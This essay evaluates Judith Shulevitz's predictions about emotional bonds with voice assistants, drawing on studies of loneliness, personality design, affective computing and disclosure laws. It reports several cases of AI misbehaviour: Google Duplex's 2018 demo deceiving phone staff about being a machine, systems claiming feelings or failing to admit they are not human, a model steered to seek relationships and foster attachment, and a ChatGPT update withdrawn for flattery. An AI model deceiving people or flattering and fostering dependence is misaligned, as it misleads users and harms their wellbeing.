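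That finding supports Shulevitz less than it first appears to, because these people had chosen to speak, and someone who wants to talk about a bad day may prefer to do it aloud. The pattern did not hold in the trial, which assigned the mode at random. ChatGPT's own messages contained more emotional cues in text than in either voice, and users did not consistently respond with more feeling to the engaging voice than to the neutral one. Much of the gap on the platform probably comes from who picks voice and what they want from it.

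ChatGPT's older Standard Voice Mode turned the user's speech into text before the model saw it, which removed the prosody. Emotional signs were still slightly more frequent in that mode than in the Advanced one. Phang and colleagues suggest that users had not yet got used to the newer mode. That is possible, but the model clearly did not need to hear the user's tone for a conversation to be emotional. This bears on the last step of Shulevitz's argument, that a device able to hear feeling will become a companion.

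The same researchers followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed a given sign of emotion, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time the signs mostly stayed level or declined, though they rose for a minority. Only a minority of the 4,076 voice users surveyed regarded ChatGPT as a friend. So far, Shulevitz's description of what "we" will do fits most people badly, though it fits a few very well.

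### Who forms a bond

If a voice does not determine who becomes attached, something about the person might. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people, of whom 155 finished, to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either exchanging typed messages with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships.

Within the Replika group, however, people who had most wanted company at the start tended to see more of a mind in the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw more of a mind in it tended to report a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends (0.52), generally for the better. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the wish for company contributed to the reported effect partly through anthropomorphism, which they estimate accounts for 57% of the link. Loneliness itself did not predict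 how human the chatbot seemed.

The idea is plausible, and it explains how the need leads to a bond through belief, whereas Shulevitz explains it through the voice. But the evidence is correlational. In the other group, players who anthropomorphized their word games more also reported larger social effects from them, which suggests that some people just give high ratings. Anthropomorphism made no difference on the separate social health questionnaire. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also notes that the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the trial.

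A chatbot built to seek a relationship with the user can have more effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials with 3,534 people in which researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Their psychosocial health did not improve. This trial comes closer than any of the others to the bond that Shulevitz foresaw. But the researchers varied how the model behaved toward the user, so a maker could presumably get the same result in writing.

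### Turkle's objection

Shulevitz's 2014 essay also cites Sherry Turkle, the MIT psychologist who wrote *Alone Together*. Turkle argues that sociable machines train people of all ages to accept "the performance of connection" in place of connection. Her objection is that people expect less from one another once simulated care seems sufficient, even if no one is fooled or becomes dependent.

When Turkle said this, Siri could barely send an email. People now often rate support from chatbots above support from other people, so the objection is harder to dismiss because they can prefer the machine without lowering their standards. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose a human or an AI to talk to about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. The AI did better only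 among those who had chosen it. But talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a human. The researchers also went back to the 981 people in the four-week trial and found that their preferences had shifted away from humans and toward AI when the conversations became personal.

The best reply to Turkle is that she compares the machine with a good friend, when the alternative is often nobody. Shi and colleagues note that people who use AI for emotional support often lack access to human support. Before the conversations, their participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but considerably more judgmental. If someone would otherwise keep quiet, talking to a chatbot doesn't replace a conversation with another person.

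In most of these trials the chatbots did not relieve loneliness, which weakens that reply. 404 Media reported on a study of new college students in which texting with a random person had a significant effect on loneliness and talking to a chatbot had none. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, which fits the reply to Turkle. More chatbot use also predicted more loneliness later, as Turkle would expect, but only on a single-question measure of loneliness. The effect was not significant on a broader measure of social connection.

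## How designers give assistants a personality

Amazon and Google both employ people to decide what their assistants are like to talk to. Shulevitz visited both companies for her 2018 essay and found that each had a "personality team", though she told CBS News that neither would say how large its team was. Toni Reid, then a vice president for Alexa, wanted its personality to match Amazon's values: "Smart, humble, sometimes funny." Shulevitz notes that this is partly ordinary brand management, but a personality also makes a voice easier to relate to.

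### Writing the character

Google hired Emma Coats, a former Pixar storyboard artist, to refine its Assistant's character. Her main rule was that the Assistant could talk like a person but "should never pretend to be one". She compared it to the fish in *Finding Nemo*, which have human emotions but live as fish. If someone asks for its favorite ice cream, the Assistant might reply that you can't go wrong with Neapolitan. That answer recommends a flavor without claiming that the Assistant has tasted it. Alexa's writers did something similar with marriage proposals to Alexa, which Amazon says a million people made in 2017. Alexa declined by saying that it was in the cloud and the suitor was on Earth.

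In practice, the rule was stricter about bodies than about feelings. When Shulevitz said she was lonely, the Assistant acknowledged that it had no arms but said it wished it could hug her, though software can't wish for things either. Other systems did worse. In *Mirages*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues argue against needless humanlike features and cite their earlier finding that about a quarter of dialogue systems' responses claimed abilities or activities that only living things have. They also cite a test in which research systems and commercial voice assistants mostly failed to answer truthfully when asked whether they were human.

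James Giangola, who designed conversations for Google Assistant, worked on making it sound normal. He showed Shulevitz how it should answer a man who tries to book a flight for June 31. In the first version, the Assistant replied that there are only 30 days in June. Giangola found this stiff because people tend to put new information at the end of a sentence, and this one ended with June, which the man had just mentioned. The second version was "Actually, June has only 30 days." It ends with the number of days, which the man needs to hear, and "actually" gently signals a correction. Both changes would work equally well in writing, so an assistant seems human partly because of good dialogue, which has little to do with its voice.

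Giangola gave the voice actress an invented biography for her character, who came from Colorado, was the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, had won $100,000 on a children's edition of *Jeopardy!*, and enjoyed kayaking. A colleague asked how anyone could sound as if they were into kayaking. After one audition, Giangola asked him whether the candidate had sounded energetic enough for it, and he admitted that she hadn't. Users never hear the biography, which was meant to draw a particular prosody from the actress. In Schroeder and Epley's experiments, expressive intonation made listeners think a human had written the words.

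Amazon has since let users choose Alexa's personality. Alexa+, the version that runs on large language models, has four optional styles called Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Amazon builds each style from five dimensions: expressiveness, formality, directness, humor and "emotional openness", which runs from reserved to enthusiastic. Users can combine a style with any of eight voices. Shulevitz had to imagine most of her cheerful young waiter, but Alexa+ users can choose a personality close to his.

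### Duplex

In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that makes phone calls for its users. It used a woman's voice to book a haircut and a man's voice to ask about a restaurant table. It hesitated and said "um", and neither person who answered realized the caller was a machine.

Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain in *Google Duplex* that Duplex added the hesitations when it joined very different units of sound or needed time to process what it had heard, much as people hesitate while gathering their thoughts. The engineers also adjusted its timing. Duplex could answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second, but sometimes sounded more natural if it waited before replying to a complicated sentence. Scott Huffman, who ran engineering for the Assistant, told reporters that people had hung up on an early, awkward version. Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex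 bot for a summer rollout*, quotes him as saying that the success rate rose with every step toward a more natural sound.

According to Fortune (2018), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" because Duplex did not disclose that it was a bot and used its "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line. In a statement printed by TechRadar's *Relax*, Google replied that it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in" and that the recordings came from an early demo. Before the criticism, Leviathan and Matias had written that transparency mattered, but they promised only to experiment with the right approach.

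By late June, Duplex introduced itself at the start of its calls as Google's automated booking service and said it was recording, but it still used "um". When an Associated Press reporter, playing a restaurant employee, objected to the recording, Duplex offered a call on an unrecorded line, and a human operator called back within minutes. Google said that Duplex could now complete four out of five tasks without human help.

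Tufekci was right about the May recordings, whatever the engineers intended. The employees were mistaken about who was calling, and Google had given them no way to correct the mistake. Shulevitz was never in that position with her Assistant, and she herself points out that the owner of a smart speaker has at least opted in. In the June version, Duplex introduced itself as a machine, so it could say "um" without fooling anyone. This suggests that the deception came from concealing what Duplex was.

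Calls like these are now a standard product. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a voice model for phone calls, including restaurant reservations, whose tone, pace and style developers can set. Yelp uses the model to answer restaurants' phones, and its chief technology officer says callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. If so, they may be dropping the special way of talking to machines that Cohn and colleagues recorded when people spoke to Alexa.

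### Detecting emotion, then performing it

Shulevitz expected machines to learn first to detect emotion in a voice and then to perform it. Much of her account of detection comes from Rosalind Picard, the MIT engineer who named the field "affective computing". Picard told her that most AI research deals with nouns and verbs, the content of what people say and do, whereas she studies the adverbs, such as whether someone picks up a phone angrily or in happy expectation. Computers could already measure pitch, volume and tempo, but matching them to moods was harder. Björn Schuller, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had taught machines to spot sarcasm by looking for a mismatch between words and tone, as when someone says "super" on hearing that their car needs another week in the shop.

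Products that attempt both detection and performance arrived within about seven years:

- **Amazon** released Nova Sonic, a model that takes in speech and produces it, in April 2025. In Amazon's example, a customer planning a trip to Hawaii starts to sound worried about the cost, and the travel agent's voice becomes more reassuring as it looks up prices. Parts of the model power Alexa+, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Amazon Nova Sonic voice model* (2025).
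- **Google** offers developers a setting called Affective Dialog, with which a model "attempts to understand and respond" to the user's tone and emotional expression, in the words of Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*. Its consumer assistant, Gemini Live, might answer someone who sounds stressed in a calmer voice, as 9to5Google's *Gemini Live native audio more widely rolling out on Android* describes.
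- **OpenAI** gave ChatGPT a new voice model in July 2026 that listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that it can murmur "mhmm" while the user is talking, to show that it is paying attention.

Shulevitz was right about the direction of the technology, though Amazon combined the two stages in one model. The companies' own descriptions don't show how often the software reads a mood correctly. Shulevitz told BackStory that computers could already read moods as well as people, and sometimes better. Five years later, Abercrombie and colleagues wrote that dialogue systems could not correctly recognize emotions and were prone to amplifying them inappropriately.

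Shulevitz expected a bond to follow, but in the four-week ChatGPT trial, even the engaging voice had no significant effect on emotional dependence. OpenAI still takes the possibility seriously. In 2024 its testers noticed users of an earlier model, GPT-4o, "using language that might indicate forming connections with the model", according to Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024).

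OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance. OpenAI introduced this kind of test for its text models the year before, to check whether replies break its rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. On prompts from real users, the new main voice model scored 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for the model it replaced. On artificial prompts, the new model scored 0.91 and the old one 0.72.

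The fall was not statistically significant, but the result is still disappointing. OpenAI built the real-user set from cases that the old models had handled imperfectly, which should make a new model look better by comparison. The score for requests about illicit behavior did rise, from 0.74 to 0.97. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous than artificial ones, and that people persist in steering the model. The test grades the model's replies, so it cannot show whether anyone became dependent. OpenAI says it is also monitoring emotional reliance after launch, which could show this.

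### What Shulevitz fears

Her most serious objection is commercial. She asked BackStory's listeners whether it wouldn't be dangerous to bond emotionally with something that is "actually there to sell you stuff". Amazon's public statements show this motive. Amazon (2025) advertises that Alexa+ knows what its customers have bought and how they like to pay, and says that talking to it feels like "engaging with an insightful friend". Fortune (2025) reports that Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, described a business model that draws on the company's retail sales.

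Shulevitz offers no evidence that affection for an assistant makes people buy more, but there is some evidence that it makes them keep the one they have. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites a study in which users who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. That reluctance would be valuable to a company trying to keep customers within its own range of devices. Shulevitz also fears that people could bond with an assistant that has ties to a government, but this is conjecture, and she gives no example.

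In *The New Republic*, Shulevitz made a simpler complaint: "Friends don't collect data on friends". At the time, Apple kept recordings of questions to Siri for up to two years. It removed the identifying number after six months, but a privacy advocate told her that the recordings could still be traced to a phone. This objection rests on evidence, and it holds whether or not people become attached to their assistants.

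Shulevitz objects to "frictionless" buying because it leaves less room for reflection. Reid used the word to mean the convenience of not having to walk to the computer or enter a passcode. Shulevitz pictured consumers imprisoned by their every whim, and quoted the urbanist Adam Greenfield, who argues that such technology is meant to "short-circuit the process of reflection" between noticing a desire and satisfying it in the market. Amazon has since gone further than either described. Panay said that Alexa would learn a customer's grocery habits and eventually "just order ahead of time", so the customer would not even need to notice a desire.

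The feature exists, but it has not been shown to cause harm. Few people think hard before buying more milk. Amazon offers the same shopping assistant on its website, where it can show a year of price history and compare products, both of which might encourage second thoughts. It can also automate purchases there, so the loss of reflection does not depend on a voice.

Shulevitz also worried that assistants would flatter people "in our ugliest moments", when a real friend would offer tough love. This was conjecture in 2018 but is now her best-supported prediction about character. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering. Amazon describes its Sweet style as the user's "biggest cheerleader". It also offers a sarcastic style, Sassy, but a user who picks it has chosen to be teased, which is different from hearing an unwelcome truth. The flattery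 comes mainly from the words rather than the voice, so a text-only chatbot can flatter people too.

The last two objections are almost entirely conjecture. One is that a world full of sociable assistants would leave no silence for original thought. Amazon promises that Alexa+ "fades into the background", but also advertises that it will speak unprompted about heavy traffic or a gift that has gone on sale. At home, people can still do what Shulevitz does and unplug the device.

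Shulevitz also warns that children will learn shallow versions of feeling. She argues that emotion labels cannot capture the variety of human sentiment, so children who grow up with assistants trained on them may become less able to name and understand what they feel. Her claim about labels is plausible, because if several workers must agree on each label, the method favors clear, conventional expressions over mixed ones. Her claim about children assumes that they learn about feelings more from assistants than from their families, books and friends, which nobody has shown. Nautilus treats the effect of assistants on children's emotional development as an open question. Shulevitz's description of the replies as "canned" is also out of date, because language models compose new ones.

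### The designers' case

Shulevitz reports the case for these products fairly. Reid told her that the Echo appeals to people mainly because it frees their hands, and that it brought music back into Reid's house after years without it. Shulevitz's family had the same experience. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, including to practice languages and to chat on their commute. Leviathan and Matias point out that Duplex could also help people who are hard of hearing or do not speak the local language by making calls for them.

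In a 2018 survey by National Public Radio and Edison Research, close to half of the parents who had recently bought a smart speaker gave reducing screen time as a reason. Shulevitz's daughter-in-law bought one because her two-year-old expected television whenever he saw a computer screen. The survey didn't measure how long children spent on screens after the purchase. The argument has also weakened because Amazon now sells Echo devices with screens, and ChatGPT displays pictures and charts while it talks.

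Designers also have to plan for people in distress, who talk to assistants whether or not the designers intended it. In 2018, when a user mentioned depression, Alexa expressed sympathy, suggested talking to a friend or doctor, and gave the number of a support organization. OpenAI's system can now interrupt a reply, offer a crisis line, or end a risky conversation. These precautions are sensible, but neither company's description shows how many people go on to get help.

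A machine also does not tire of listening, which was the attraction of the car that Taniya Mishra imagined. Judith Newman described a real case in *To Siri with Love*, her book about her autistic son Gus, who was obsessed with weather patterns and train timetables. She told Lee (2017), in *What's So Funny About Autism?*, that the book grew out of an article about his relationship with Siri. Gus gained something from a listener that never lost patience with a subject, though a mother's account of one boy cannot show how often this happens.

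### Disclosure and plainer machines

Lawmakers have responded by making companies disclose that the speaker is a machine. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Under the Act, this requirement applies from August 2, 2026. The same article covers emotion recognition, so a call center that analyzed customers' voices for anger would have to tell them it was doing so.

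In the United States, the rules differ by state. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It covers online accounts, so it probably doesn't apply to phone calls like Duplex's. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's companion chatbot law, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users the company knows are minors.

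The California companion law exempts smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor tend to draw emotional responses from the user. The Echo that Shulevitz owned in 2018 would probably have been exempt. Alexa+ remembers what users tell it and has a setting for warmth, so its exemption is much less certain.

Disclosure works well when people mistake a machine for a person, which was the problem with Duplex. Shulevitz already knew that the Assistant was software, and if she is right that knowing this does not stop a social reaction, disclosure can do less about that reaction. But knowing did greatly weaken the social response in Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment.

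How long the effect lasts is less clear. TechRepublic's *Google Search Live Gets a Gemini Audio Upgrade for Smoother Replies* repeats a Shopify executive's remark to Google that users "often forget they're talking to AI within a minute". He meant it as praise and gave no measurements, but if he is roughly right, a reminder every three hours is very little. Gratch's experiment suggests that telling people they are talking to AI could also encourage them to confess.

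Designers can instead change the assistant itself. Abercrombie and colleagues recommend being careful with features that make software seem human, including personas, pleasantries, expressions of empathy and the word "I". They cite developers who penalized their system in training for appearing to have preferences, feelings or religious beliefs. An assistant's voice need not sound human either. Robots in film and television often speak with echoes or creaks that suit the character, but real products nearly always sound like people.

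Making an assistant sound less human has drawbacks. People hung up on the early Duplex, and a company that makes its assistant duller risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Some humanlike features are also useful. A hesitation can make listeners less confident in an answer, which helps when the answer may be wrong. Designers could keep the features that help with a task and drop those that only imply an inner life. Under that rule, Duplex could keep its "um", and Google Assistant could still offer a lonely user a joke or some music, but it would no longer say it wished it had arms.
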